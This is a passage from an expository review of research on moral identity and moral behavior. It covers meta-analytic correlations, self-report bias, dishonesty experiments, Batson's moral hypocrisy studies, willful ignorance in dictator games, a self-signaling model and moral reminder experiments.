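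The average correlation between moral identity and moral behavior was .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .19 to .25. Moral identity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in behavior. If scores and behavior both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people will behave more morally about 57% of the time. This is better than chance, but an employer trying to choose the more honest of two applicants would gain little from the questionnaire.

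The average correlation was almost the same for helping others (.22), refraining from harming them (.22) and following ethical standards at work (.24). Hertz and Krettenauer had expected a stronger link with helping, because people are freer to decide whether to help than whether to obey a prohibition. Published and unpublished studies found links of about equal strength, which makes it less likely that missing unpublished studies inflated the average much.

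The design of the studies made more difference. The table sorts the same studies in several ways.

| Kind of study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All studies | .22 |
| **By how researchers measured both identity and behavior** | |
| Self-reports of both | .25 |
| Self-reported identity, with behavior observed or reported by others | .21 |
| Implicit measures of identity, or priming | .11 |
| **By how they measured behavior** | |
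| Self-reports of past behavior | .25 |
| Reports by other people | .25 |
| Self-reports of intentions | .19 |
| Direct observation | .17 |
| **By culture** | |
| Individualistic | .23 |
| Collectivistic | .14 |

The average correlation of .21 for observed or other-reported behavior combines two quite different results, .25 for reports by other people and .17 for direct observation. The average can make it seem that leaving out self-reports of behavior barely weakens the correlation, but moral identity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in acts that researchers observed themselves.

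Hertz and Krettenauer also estimate that 82% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance differences in who took part. The .22 is therefore an average of many different correlations. If the studies had all been the same size, this much variation would mean that the true correlation is close to zero in some settings and above .4 in others. The narrow confidence interval around .22 shows only how precisely the analysis estimates the average, so a school or company can't use it to judge what to expect from its own members.

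Differences in study design explain part of this disagreement. The lowest average, .11, comes from only ten results. Six came from experiments that primed participants by bringing morality to mind, instead of measuring how central it was to them. The other four used implicit measures such as reaction times. If questionnaire scores mostly reflected a wish to look moral, implicit measures should predict conduct better than questionnaires do. The low average doesn't suggest that they do, but it is weak evidence either way because it combines so few results from two very different methods.

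The cultural difference is also uncertain, because only ten studies came from collectivistic societies (South Korea, China, Hong Kong, India and Samoa) and the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. A lack of concern for moral traits probably doesn't explain it, since *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* found higher internalization in more collectivist countries. Hertz and Krettenauer suggest that people in these societies may act more on their group's norms than on their own moral identity. They add that common measures may work less well there, which would fit Jia and Krettenauer's objection that the concept itself is Western.

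Hertz and Krettenauer's average leaves open whether symbolization predicts moral behavior as well as internalization does, less well or not at all. When a study reported separate results for the two dimensions, Hertz and Krettenauer used only the one for internalization, because earlier work had found it more predictive and because the symbolization statements cover only a few of the ways people can express a moral identity. This was a reasonable way to avoid counting the same participants twice, but it may make Aquino and Reed's questionnaire as a whole look slightly more predictive than it is.

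Hertz and Krettenauer also compare moral identity with other predictors of moral behavior. Earlier meta-analyses found that moral judgment explains no more than 10% of the variation, or a correlation of at most about .32. The emotions that children and adolescents expect to feel after acting rightly or wrongly correlated .18 with their behavior. The average effect across social psychology is about .21. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological factors, so researchers have no reason to give it priority.

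This undercuts the common claim that moral identity is the best available predictor of moral behavior. However, it doesn't test Blasi's idea that moral judgment guides conduct more reliably in people with a central moral identity. Testing that would require measuring judgment, identity and conduct in the same people. Moral identity could greatly strengthen the link between judgment and conduct and still have only a modest correlation with conduct.

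### Bias in self-reports

Moral identity has a higher average correlation with self-reports of past behavior (.25) than with observed behavior (.17). One plausible reason is shared self-report bias, since people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire may do so on the next. Another is that a person's report of how often she helped people last year covers many occasions, whereas an experimenter usually sees only one.

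Two other averages in the table fit breadth better than bias as an explanation. Statements of intention averaged only .19, though they should be at least as open to bias as statements about the past, since nothing has happened yet to contradict them. Reports by other people, who have less reason to flatter the person, averaged .25. Bias alone would predict a higher average for intentions than for other people's reports. Breadth would predict the lower one, because intentions usually concern one particular situation and other people's reports usually cover many.

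This argument isn't conclusive, and bias and breadth may both contribute. The differences between the four ways of measuring behavior fell just short of statistical significance, and a parent or colleague may have come to share someone's flattering view of herself.

A single study based only on self-reports cannot separate them. *The association between moral identity and prosocial behavior among college students* surveyed 502 students at two Chinese universities, who rated their moral identity and then how well 26 descriptions of helping fit them, from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". Internalization correlated .35 with the helping score, and symbolization correlated .32. The .35 is well above the average for studies of this type and more than twice the average for collectivistic societies.

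The study left out 12 students whose answers suggested a strong wish to look good, but including them made little difference to the results. It also used a common test for shared bias, which checks whether one factor dominates all the answers. The largest factor explained about 12% of the variation, far below the usual warning level of 40%.

But a bias can matter well below 40%. If a habit of favorable self-description accounted for just 12% of the variation in both the identity score and the helping score, it would by itself produce a correlation of .12 between them, about a third of the .35 that the study found.

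The study also can't show whether anyone helped. A student who says anonymous giving is very much like him may never have done it. Separate scores for the questionnaire's public and anonymous helping items could have shown whether students high in symbolization lean toward helping when others can see, but the reported correlations use a total score that combines the two.

The study also estimates that moral sensitivity (noticing moral issues) and moral disengagement (making excuses for wrongdoing) together mediate 17% of the association between internalization and helping. This estimate assumes that identity influences sensitivity and disengagement, and that these influence helping. A single survey can't establish those causal links.

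*Moral identity internalization and symbolization in relation to body donation willingness* (2026) surveyed 2,327 Chinese students in the health professions about their willingness to donate their bodies. This measure is even further from conduct, since many people who are willing to donate never sign the form. Internalization was more strongly related to willingness than symbolization was, with an increase of 56% per standard deviation compared with 23%. Among the Delaware graduates, symbolization had the slightly stronger relationship. Body donation is rarely visible to others in everyday life, so symbolization may fit it less well than it fits volunteering. Neither dimension was related to willingness among nursing students or religious participants.

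Moral identity seems more closely related to moral feelings than to moral acts. Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019), in *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, combined 57 studies and found an average correlation of .32 between moral identity and moral emotions. The correlation was highest for sympathy, empathy and compassion (.41) and lowest for moral anger, contempt and disgust (.16). Since "compassionate" is one of the nine traits in Aquino and Reed's questionnaire, part of the .41 may come from asking people similar questions twice.

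The correlation was also higher for what people generally feel (.38) than for what they feel at a given moment (.24). This resembles the gap between reports of past behavior and observed acts, and it has the same two possible explanations. A description of usual feelings covers more occasions, and it is more similar to a moral identity questionnaire.

Moral identity might affect conduct partly through emotion. Someone who cares about being kind may feel more sympathy and help because of it. The averages suggest that emotion accounts for only a small part of the link between moral identity and behavior. Multiplying the link between identity and emotion (.32) by the link between expected emotion and behavior (.18) gives about .06, much less than the overall link of .22. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different emotions and age groups.

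### Cheating and lying in online tasks

Hertz and Krettenauer included studies up to July 2015. Two later papers measured dishonesty directly. The researchers preregistered at least some of these studies, making their methods and planned analyses public before collecting data. The results are somewhat weaker than the earlier average for observed behavior and depend on how the researchers detected cheating.

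Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, had online participants divide a five-minute and a twenty-minute arithmetic task between themselves and an anonymous partner. Participants could take the short task, take the long one or flip a coin of their own and report the result. In the preregistered study of 607 people, both tasks paid the same. About 53% openly took the short task, 7% took the long one and 40% chose the coin.

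Of the 242 people who chose the coin, 168 said that it had landed on the short task. A fair coin would have done so for about 121, so roughly 47 people must have lied. Dong and colleagues measured only internalization, and people with higher scores were less likely to take the short task openly. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the odds of another choice by 33%. But internalization did not significantly predict what people reported after flipping the coin. Dong and colleagues conclude that moral identity motivates people to appear moral but not to be honest in private.

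The data don't establish such a sharp contrast. The estimate for the coin reports was also in the honest direction, at 12% higher odds per point, but it was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% lower odds to 64% higher odds, which includes the 33% higher odds for the open choice. As a correlation, the interval is roughly −.1 to .2, which also includes the .17 that Hertz and Krettenauer found for observed behavior.

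The coin flip also can't reliably show which individuals lied. Most of the 168 people who reported the short task were telling the truth, but the analysis couldn't separate them from the liars, which makes any real link between moral identity and honesty look weaker.

An earlier experiment of theirs solved this problem by replacing the coin with a computer program that always assigned the long task. Anyone who used the program and then started the short task had cheated, and 88% did. This time internalization did predict honesty, with 53% higher odds per point. Dong and colleagues suggest participants may have realized the researchers could trace their choice, which would fit a concern with appearances. But the program also identified each cheater correctly, which would strengthen the correlation even if nobody thought about being watched. The experiment changed both traceability and the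 accuracy of the measurement, so it can't show which mattered.

Some participants probably made the open choice out of fairness rather than concern for appearances. Those who chose the coin gave up a guaranteed short task, and those who took the long task accepted fifteen extra minutes of arithmetic. In two earlier experiments, internalization predicted the open choice only among participants whom the researchers had led to feel morally superior, so it may not always predict even public choices.

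In *Morality in the flesh*, Scattolin, Panasiti and Aglioti (2022) gave people a financial incentive to exaggerate how well they had done. In their first study, 658 Italian speakers looked for differences between two pictures for 45 seconds. There were only five differences, but the instructions claimed that there were ten and that most people found only five in that time. In one round, participants earned €0.30 for each difference above five that they reported, and those who reported the most could win another €10.

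Internalization correlated −.10 with the number of false differences, so people with higher scores lied slightly less. The direction fits the meta-analysis, but the correlation is at the low end, accounting for about 1% of the variation. It was not among the study's preregistered hypotheses, which were about how people experience their bodies. Participants also answered the moral identity questions after the task, so having just lied for money may have led people to rate morality as less important to them.

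Honest mistakes probably weakened the correlation too. In the round that didn't reward exaggeration, 12.5% of participants still reported more than five differences, compared with about 17% in the paid round. Many of the supposed lies may have come from people who miscounted or thought they saw a difference that wasn't there.

These studies measured how much being moral matters to people. How moral people think they are can relate to conduct quite differently. Keller and Szakál (2025), in *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior*, reminded students of common forms of dishonesty, such as cheating for better grades. These students rated themselves as less honest than other students did, but then exaggerated their die rolls less in a prize draw. A lower opinion of one's own honesty can therefore accompany more honest behavior, at least for a short time.

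### What one act can show

Each of these studies observed only a few choices, and even honest people slip occasionally. Averaging over several acts reduces the effect of these slips, so a score that barely predicts one act can predict general conduct better.

Suppose researchers observe ten moral acts by each person, such as returning extra change, giving to a collection and admitting a mistake. Any two acts correlate .20, so a person who does one is only slightly more likely to do another. If the moral identity score correlates .17 with each act, and the acts vary equally, it correlates about .32 with the average of all ten.

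If each act has a standard deviation of 1, its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is also 1. The ten acts contribute 10 to the variance of their sum. Each act is also linked with nine others, which adds 90 × .20 = 18. The total is 28, so the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of 28, about 5.29. The links between the score and the ten acts add up to 10 × .17 = 1.7. The correlation between the score and the sum is therefore:

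*r* = (10 × .17) / √(10 + 90 × .20) = 1.7 / 5.29 ≈ .32

Moral identity scores account for about 10% of the variation in conduct over ten acts, whether the acts are summed or averaged, compared with 3% for a single act. Of two people, the one with the higher score would behave more morally over the ten acts about 60% of the time, compared with 55% for a single act. Each further act raises the correlation by less, and even with an unlimited number of acts it would not go above .38.

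The same formula gives .25 for an average of only three acts, which matches the figure for self-reports of past behavior. Breadth could therefore explain the whole gap between self-reports and observed acts, even if the self-reports were unbiased. But the .20 is an assumption, so the calculation doesn't show that breadth is the actual explanation.

The example also assumes that the score predicts every act equally well. If it predicted only five of the ten acts and had no link to the other five, its correlation with the average would be .16, slightly lower than its correlation with any one of the five it predicts. If it predicted all ten but the acts correlated .40 with each other instead of .20, its correlation with the average would be .25, because each additional act would add less new information.

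A correlation of .17 or .32 does not show that moral identity causes moral conduct. Averaging strengthens any consistent relation between moral identity scores and conduct, even one that arises only because people who have given to every food drive remember it when they fill in the questionnaire.

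## Experiments that vary audience, recognition and excuses

A shopper who wants to be honest and one who only wants to look honest will both return ten dollars they were given by mistake if the cashier is watching. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to let people look honest without being honest. One way is to make the act private, and another is to supply an excuse, such as a receipt so confusing that anyone might have missed the mistake. If the experimenter randomly assigns who gets the audience or the excuse, the difference in the share of people who return the money shows how much the audience or the excuse matters.

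An audience also brings a risk of punishment and reminds people of the rules, so people may act differently in front of one for reasons other than appearances. Even when no one is watching, the shopper knows what she did. If she wants to see herself as honest, she may return the money in an empty shop and keep it only when she has an excuse she can believe.

### Batson's coin-flip experiments

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes how the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had participants divide two tasks between themselves and another person. One task earned a ticket in a raffle for $30, and the other was boring and earned nothing. Participants decided alone behind a closed door. The experimenters told them they would never meet the other person, who would not know that a participant had divided the tasks.

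In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), 16 of 20 participants took the raffle task for themselves, although only one said afterwards that this was moral. This shows that people often put themselves first, but it doesn't show that they want to look moral. In the second study, the researchers therefore told participants that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the raffle task, and left a coin they could flip.

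Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin, and nine of those ten took the raffle task. With a fair coin, nine or more of ten flippers would win that task only about 1% of the time, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result. Those who didn't flip took the raffle task just as often, but they rated the morality of their choice 3.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.1 for those who took the task after flipping.

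As in Dong and colleagues' coin-flip study, some of the flippers probably won the better task honestly, which might explain why the flippers rated themselves so highly. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested this explanation in *Moral hypocrisy* and found no support for it. According to Sie, the researchers secretly watched the flips through a tiny opening in the paper covering a window. People who flipped the coin and cheated still rated their choice higher on average (5.6) than those who took the raffle task without flipping (3.9), though the gap was smaller than in the earlier study.

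In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered whether people might deceive themselves by believing that the coin had favored them, or by avoiding comparing what they did with their own standard of fairness. Labeling the sides of the coin, so that nobody could be confused about what each side meant, made no difference. But when a mirror hung on the wall, the flips came out fair, and only 62% of those who didn't flip took the raffle task. Batson and colleagues think the mirror made it harder for people to avoid comparing their behavior with their standard.

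But a mirror may also make people feel watched, which could affect someone who cares only about other people's opinions. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies with 320 people that cast doubt on self-deception as an explanation. Participants were willing to let a coin determine the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, so they probably knew what they were doing.

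Batson's team also varied whether the other person would learn how participants had assigned the tasks. Sie reports that when the other person was going to learn this, the share of participants who used the coin rose from 50% to 80%, but participants got the raffle task as often as before. The audience led more people to use a fair procedure without making the outcome fairer, as we would expect from moral hypocrisy.

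With electric shocks at stake, only 30% flipped the coin, and everyone took the better task. Someone who only wanted to look fair could still have flipped the coin and ignored the result, so this looks more like what *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001) calls overpowered integrity, in which people start out intending to be moral but give up when they see what they would have to sacrifice.

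Sie, a philosopher, doubts that taking the better task was wrong. If two people notice an expensive bracelet on the sidewalk at the same moment, they have equal claims to it. But someone who notices it alone doesn't owe a share to a person who arrives a moment later, and the participants were in some ways like that first person. On Sie's view, the experimenters' talk of fairness made an optional kindness look like a duty, and participants endorsed a principle that they don't follow in everyday life.

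This is a good defense of the people who took the raffle task without flipping the coin. It works less well for those who flipped the coin, lost and took the task anyway, because they had chosen the fair procedure themselves. Sie thinks such people care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives.

In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concludes that his team found "little evidence of moral integrity". That is a reasonable description of the experiments, but they used small groups and made it very easy to appear fair without being fair. They show that many people will take such an opportunity, but they don't show that few people are honest without one.

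### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let people create their own excuse. They used a version of the dictator game, in which the dictator chooses how much money both players get and the receiver has no say. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the receiver $1, while option B gave each of them $5. Seventy-four percent of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that the receiver would get $4 more.

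In another version, dictators knew what they would earn themselves but not what the receiver would earn. They were equally likely to be playing either of two games:

| Dictator's choice | Dictator gets | Receiver gets in the conflict game | Receiver gets in the aligned game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Dictators could click a free button to find out which game they were playing. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% didn't click. Of those, 86% chose A, accepting a 50% chance that the receiver would get only $1.

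The conflict game gives the cleanest comparison with the original version because it offered the same choice. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that only 37% of dictators in this game chose the fair option, half the original rate. Among those who clicked, 75% were fair, but everyone who stayed ignorant took the extra dollar. If the dictators in the two versions were otherwise alike, about half of those who would have been fair with full information were selfish when they could avoid that information.

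If people were simply either generous or selfish, the share of fair choices would have stayed the same. Generous dictators would always click, because the information is free and might change their choice, and selfish dictators would choose A in either version. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people in the original version were fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

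But clicking also takes a little effort and delays payment, and people tend to leave things as they are. Larson and Capra removed these differences by having dictators open one of two paper folders, only one of which revealed the receiver's payments. In their experiment with 54 students, fair choices fell from 78% to 22%.

They also tried to keep the dictators' choices secret from the experimenters, so that nobody would be generous just to impress them. But their instructions had dictators sign a form with the amount they had taken and their student ID or Social Security number. A careful dictator might have worried that the experimenters could use the form to find out she had taken $6.

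*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 56 results from 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided the information when they could, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. The effect seems real, but it is less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, argue that ignorance lets people keep believing they would have done the right thing if they had known. In experiments from an earlier version of their paper, many people looked at the information only after deciding, and some paid to avoid it. Laziness or lack of interest would not explain either behavior.

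Wanting to protect one's image may explain only part of the avoidance. Exley and Kessler (2023) compared how often people avoided information when it affected their image and when it did not. They found that image concerns contributed, but less than earlier work had suggested.

Some people may also think that fairness demands less of them when they don't know what their choice will do. Choosing A in ignorance would then fit their own standards. Spiekermann replies that people have a duty to find out the facts when this is easy and likely to lead to a better outcome. A dictator who could have clicked but didn't has failed in that duty, even if she sincerely thinks she did nothing wrong.

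Excuses can also change what people think is fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which participants each stuffed ten envelopes but were paid arbitrarily different rates. Those with the higher rate decided how to divide the joint earnings, and kept 59% on average. When they then divided money between two strangers who had been paid the same two rates, they still gave more to the person with the higher rate, although they had nothing to gain. Participants who made only the second decision split the money evenly.

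Some of the dictators had apparently come to believe in the rule that had favored them. Something similar may have happened in one of Batson's mirror experiments, in which the experimenters hadn't mentioned fairness beforehand. Some of the unfairness returned, and four participants said the most moral thing was to take the better task themselves. People with such flexible standards can keep a good moral self-image without deceiving themselves about what they did.

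Experimenters can also give dictators an excuse by controlling what the receiver knows. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner, whose study Spiekermann also describes, had 701 people play a dictator game through a German newspaper's website. Each dictator had either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. A receiver who got €500 without knowing the sum might think the dictator had split €1,000 evenly.

Among dictators with €3,000 to divide, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when receivers would not learn the total, compared with 2.6% when they would. So the excuse had an effect, but only about one person in twenty seems to have used it this way. How often people exploit an excuse depends heavily on the situation, so it is risky to infer a general rate of hypocrisy from any one experiment.

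### Which people respond to recognition

These group averages don't show whether people with a central moral identity depend less on an audience. *When does recognition increase charitable behavior?* (Winterich, Mittal and Aquino, 2013) reports three studies of donating and volunteering that examined this. Recognition increased giving among people with high symbolization and low internalization. It had no effect on people with high internalization, whatever their symbolization.

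For example, a charity might offer to print donors' names in its newsletter. The offer could persuade a man who does things that show others he is generous but cares less about generosity in private. It would probably make no difference to a woman who sees being generous as essential to who she is, even if she also shows it publicly by wearing charity T-shirts.

People with high internalization may not care who sees them give, or they may already have been giving as much as they were willing to, so recognition could add little. "Low" internalization is also relative. Among Aquino and Reed's graduates, someone one standard deviation below average still scored about 4.2 out of 5. If Winterich and colleagues' participants were similar, many of those who responded to recognition had agreed that being moral mattered to them.

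*Moral Identity and Subjective Well-Being* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2021) summarizes research with a similar result. When people expected recognition for helping, symbolization was more strongly related to helping among those with low internalization. This supports the idea that symbolization partly reflects a concern with appearances.

But Cui and colleagues also cite research in which symbolization predicted both public and private helping better than internalization did. If symbolization only measured a wish for recognition, it shouldn't predict private helping so well. That research relied on self-reports, so people may have exaggerated how much they help in private. Or symbolization may partly reflect how much people help, whether or not anyone notices.

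The two dimensions can work in opposite directions. Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker (2008), in *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment*, studied customer service employees who sabotage rude customers. Rude treatment was more strongly associated with sabotage among employees with high symbolization than among those with low symbolization, but this difference was smaller among employees with high internalization. Averaging the two scores could hide both effects.

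One possible explanation is that people who express their morality publicly are quicker to punish those who violate it. They might see leaving a rude customer on hold as justice. But the study didn't assign employees to levels of symbolization, so something else about these employees could explain the difference.

People can also display their morality by judging others. In *Being Good to Look Good* (2022), Dong and other colleagues found that people who reported a stronger moral character judged other people's wrongdoing more harshly than their own. Moral identity was one of the measures of character. The double standard was strongest among people who cared a lot about their reputation.

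This is better evidence of a link between moral identity and appearances than Dong and colleagues' earlier coin-flip study. It also suggests that the same score can mean different things. Condemning a colleague's padded expense claim requires no sacrifice and makes a good impression, so it appeals to someone who wants to look moral. A person who cares little about her reputation has less reason to judge the colleague more strictly than she judges herself.

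### Do people only want to appear moral?

Frimer, Schaefer and Oakes (2014), in *Moral Actor, Selfish Agent*, argue that the wish to appear moral is built into how people think about themselves. They distinguish the actor, the self that others watch, from the agent, the self that pursues goals. People's goals sounded more moral when they described themselves as actors than as agents. Frimer and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to behave selfishly while appearing moral.

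The researchers brought out the actor by having people rate the importance of various goals, and the agent by having them describe their goals in their own words. The standard moral identity questionnaire also uses ratings, so it may mostly measure how people would like others to see them.

But the two tasks differ in other ways too. A woman might truthfully rate helping her neighbors as very important and then, when asked to describe her goals, write about finishing her degree and paying off her car, because those are the things she has to plan for. She may help her neighbors whenever they need it without ever thinking of this as a goal. The finding shows that people mention moral concerns more readily when asked about them, but it doesn't show that they are insincere when they say they care.

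Hertz and Krettenauer reply to such claims with their meta-analysis, which found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behavior. They argue that people who say morality matters to them behave somewhat better, whereas moral identity scores should be unrelated to behavior if people only wanted to appear moral. They accept that this doesn't refute the experiments, because an overall positive relation could coexist with a good deal of hypocrisy and with moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel free to behave worse.

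The reply is right about the extreme version of the claim, but its prediction of a zero correlation holds only when nobody can see the behavior. Someone who badly wants to appear moral has a reason both to give high ratings on a questionnaire and to behave well in public. Hypocrisy could therefore produce a positive correlation in any study that measures visible conduct or relies on other people's reports.

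Studies of hidden conduct are a better test. The secretly recorded food donations and the small negative correlation between internalization and lying for money are both evidence against pure hypocrisy, but the evidence is weak because participants could not be sure that nobody would find out.

The experiments are also evidence against the view that people care only about appearing moral. In Dana and colleagues' conflict game, about half of the dictators chose to learn how their choice would affect the other player, and three quarters of them then gave up a dollar. Those who chose to learn could easily have stayed ignorant, which would have made a selfish choice easier to excuse. The most plausible conclusion is that people differ, and that many care about both being moral and appearing so.

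### A model of self-signaling

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a model that explains how someone can really care about being good and still use excuses. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews this model and the research that followed. The model builds on Bem's idea that people infer their own motives partly from what they do. A person's self-image is her beliefs about what kind of person she is, and she wants those beliefs to be favorable. She may therefore do something good partly because of what she will infer about herself from doing it, which economists call self-signaling.

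In a simple form of the model, a person acts if

*v* + *w* × (*b*₁ − *b*₀) > *c*

Here *v* is the intrinsic value of the act to her, for example because she cares about the person it helps, and *c* is what she gives up by doing it. The weight *w* is how much her moral self-image matters to her. Her belief that she is a good person, on a scale from 0 (certain she isn't) to 1 (certain she is), would be *b*₁ if she acted and *b*₀ if she refused.

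Take the shopper with the extra ten dollars. Suppose that sparing the cashier trouble is worth 1 to her, that her self-image has a weight of 5, and that giving up the money and walking back costs her 3. If she returns the money, her belief that she is good will be .8. If she keeps it, that belief will be .3. The benefit of returning it is then

1 + 5 × (.8 − .3) = 3.5

This is more than 3, so she goes back. Now suppose that the receipt is confusing, and she can tell herself that she may have misread it. Keeping the money would then leave her belief at .6. The benefit of returning it falls to

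1 + 5 × (.8 − .6) = 2

This is less than the cost, so she keeps the money. The excuse has made keeping it less damaging to what she believes about herself, without changing how much she cares about the cashier or about being a good person.

Her self-image is causal in the sense defined earlier. If she stopped caring about it, *w* would be zero, the benefit would be only 1, and she would keep the money even with a clear receipt. So when someone behaves worse once she has an excuse, her moral self-image may still be what makes her behave well when she has none.

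The example assumes the beliefs, but the full model derives them from what different kinds of people would do. Suppose that 60 of every 100 shoppers are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 30% of the others return the money when the receipt is clear. Then 48 good shoppers and 12 others return it, so 80% of those who return it are good. Of the 40 who keep it, 12 (30%) are good. These are the beliefs of .8 and .3 in the first calculation.

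If the receipt is so confusing that everyone keeps the money, a shopper learns nothing about herself by keeping it, and her belief stays at the original .6. The example still assumes that her belief would be .8 if she were the only one to return it. Since people's choices depend on their beliefs and their beliefs depend on those choices, the model has to find choices and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

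The same reasoning can explain why people avoid information. A dictator who clicks, finds that she is in the conflict game and takes the extra dollar has learned something unpleasant about herself. If she doesn't click, she can think that she was in a hurry and would have been fair if she had known. Looking is safer after she has made her choice, because she no longer has to choose between the money and her self-image.

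We can describe an audience instead by letting *b*₁ and *b*₀ stand for what other people would believe about her. This makes it hard to tell self-signaling from ordinary concern for reputation, since both predict that excuses will work. The model also has enough adjustable parts to fit many results after the fact, so predictions that could fail are especially valuable.

The economist Zachary Grossman tested one such prediction in 2015, using a version of the dictator game in which the dictator's choice took effect only with a certain probability. When that probability is low, a generous choice lets people feel generous and is unlikely to cost them money, so the model predicts that more people will be generous. Grossman's results didn't support this. But the finding that people look at the information after deciding favors the model, so the evidence for it is mixed.

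Although the formula is a simplification, it shows why internalization scores are ambiguous. The shopper returns the money if her self-image has a weight above 4 when the receipt is clear, or above 10 when it is confusing. But a shopper who cares enough about the cashier, with a *v* above 3, would return it even if her self-image had no weight. Both shoppers could strongly agree that they want to be honest and kind, and so get the same score. A researcher might only discover the difference by giving them both a good excuse to keep the money.

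## Experiments that activate moral identity or follow up on earlier moral acts

The ideal test of whether a moral self-image causes conduct would randomly assign people to care more about honesty, but nobody can do that. Experimenters can instead bring a shopper's moral identity to mind just before a cashier gives her too much change, or have her recall something good or bad she has done, so that she sees herself a little differently.

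These experiments come closer to the ideal test than those on audiences and excuses, but they are still limited. A reminder changes what someone is thinking about, but it probably doesn't change how much being moral matters to her.

### Reminders and cash incentives

The social-cognitive theory predicts that moral reminders will mostly affect people with low centrality and that financial incentives will mostly affect people with high centrality. Aquino and colleagues tested these predictions in four experiments with business students, using internalization scores to measure centrality.

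In the first, 92 students listed the five largest American cities, and half also listed as many of the Ten Commandments as they could. All the students then ranked five descriptions, including "a moral person" and "a successful person", by how well each described them at that moment. Finally, they imagined managing a cereal brand and said how likely they were to donate 25 cents per sale to cancer prevention, which could cost them their bonus.

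The reminder moved "a moral person" up by about one place among students one standard deviation below average in centrality, and hardly at all among students one standard deviation above. The regression coefficients imply that it raised willingness to donate by about half a standard deviation in the first group and lowered it by about a third of one in the second. Overall, it made almost no difference. The theory predicted the rise but not the drop, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

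In the second experiment, 55 students prepared to play a manager negotiating a salary with a job candidate. They knew that the job would disappear in six months and that the candidate would accept lower pay if promised two years of work. Some students could win $100 by negotiating the lowest salary, while others could win it in a random draw.

Students who could win by negotiating ranked "a moral person" lower, and "clever" and "pragmatic" higher. The drop was about 1.5 places for those with high centrality and close to zero for those with low centrality. Without the incentive, students with high centrality were less inclined to lie than the others. The incentive made them much more inclined to lie, and this difference disappeared.

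The ranking is a questionable measure of what people have in mind. When one description moves up, another has to move down, so "a moral person" might have dropped only because cleverness seemed more relevant to a negotiation. The ranking task also reminded every student of morality, because they read the words "a moral person" just before deciding whether to lie.

In the third experiment, 112 pairs of students held actual negotiations, and assistants coded the managers' answers from videotapes. When the candidate asked about job security, 22% of managers lied by guaranteeing it. The others hinted that the job might last, refused to answer or told the truth.

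The incentive multiplied the odds of lying by about 7.5 among the 57 managers with higher centrality, and by only 1.2 among the other 55. These estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.3 to 45 for the first group and 0.4 to 4 for the second, so the effects could be similar in both. The test of whether the incentive's effect depended on centrality was barely significant, with a statistic of 7.82 against a threshold of 7.815. A prize of $150 had no more effect than one of $50, although Aquino and colleagues had expected it to.

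The last experiment combined a reminder of moral traits with a temptation to act selfishly. Thirty-three students copied out either the nine moral traits from the questionnaire or the names of household objects, and then wrote a short story about themselves using those words. They then played 20 rounds of an investment game, supposedly with four other people. In each round, a player who contributed to a joint account lost 6 points, and each of the others gained 4. The experimenters faked the other players' choices so that most of them looked selfish.

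In the first four rounds, the reminder increased cooperation only among students with low centrality. In the last four, it made no difference to them, but students with high centrality who had written about moral traits contributed in two more of those rounds than those who had written about objects. Aquino and colleagues had predicted both results, reasoning that other people's selfishness gradually pushes moral identity out of mind, as a cash prize does, and that the reminder helps people with a central moral identity keep it in mind.

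However, each combination of centrality and reminder contained only seven to ten students, so two or three unusual people could have produced this pattern. The theory can also fit either result, because it predicts that a reminder will work on people with low centrality in a calm situation and on people with high centrality in a tempting one. To test it, researchers would have to say beforehand how tempting a situation is.

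If the effects are real, they would help explain why moral identity scores predict conduct only modestly. Aquino and colleagues contrast two people. One volunteers and attends religious services, and the people and activities around them keep their moral identity active. The other is under constant pressure to deliver financial results. Both might start with the same score, but the second would act on their moral identity less reliably. None of the four experiments followed anyone long enough to test this.

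### Larger tests of moral reminders

Hertz and Krettenauer found an average correlation of .11 for primed and implicit moral identity, which suggests that reminders have weak effects. A much larger test used the same Ten Commandments task as Aquino and colleagues' first experiment.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely had introduced that task in a 2008 study of cheating. They believed that people cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest, so a moral reminder should reduce cheating. Their 229 participants listed either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, with a chance of earning $10 for each grid solved. Some kept the sheet of grids and reported only a total, so they could exaggerate without being caught.

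Among those who could cheat, people who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. When nobody could cheat, both groups solved about three, so listing the commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

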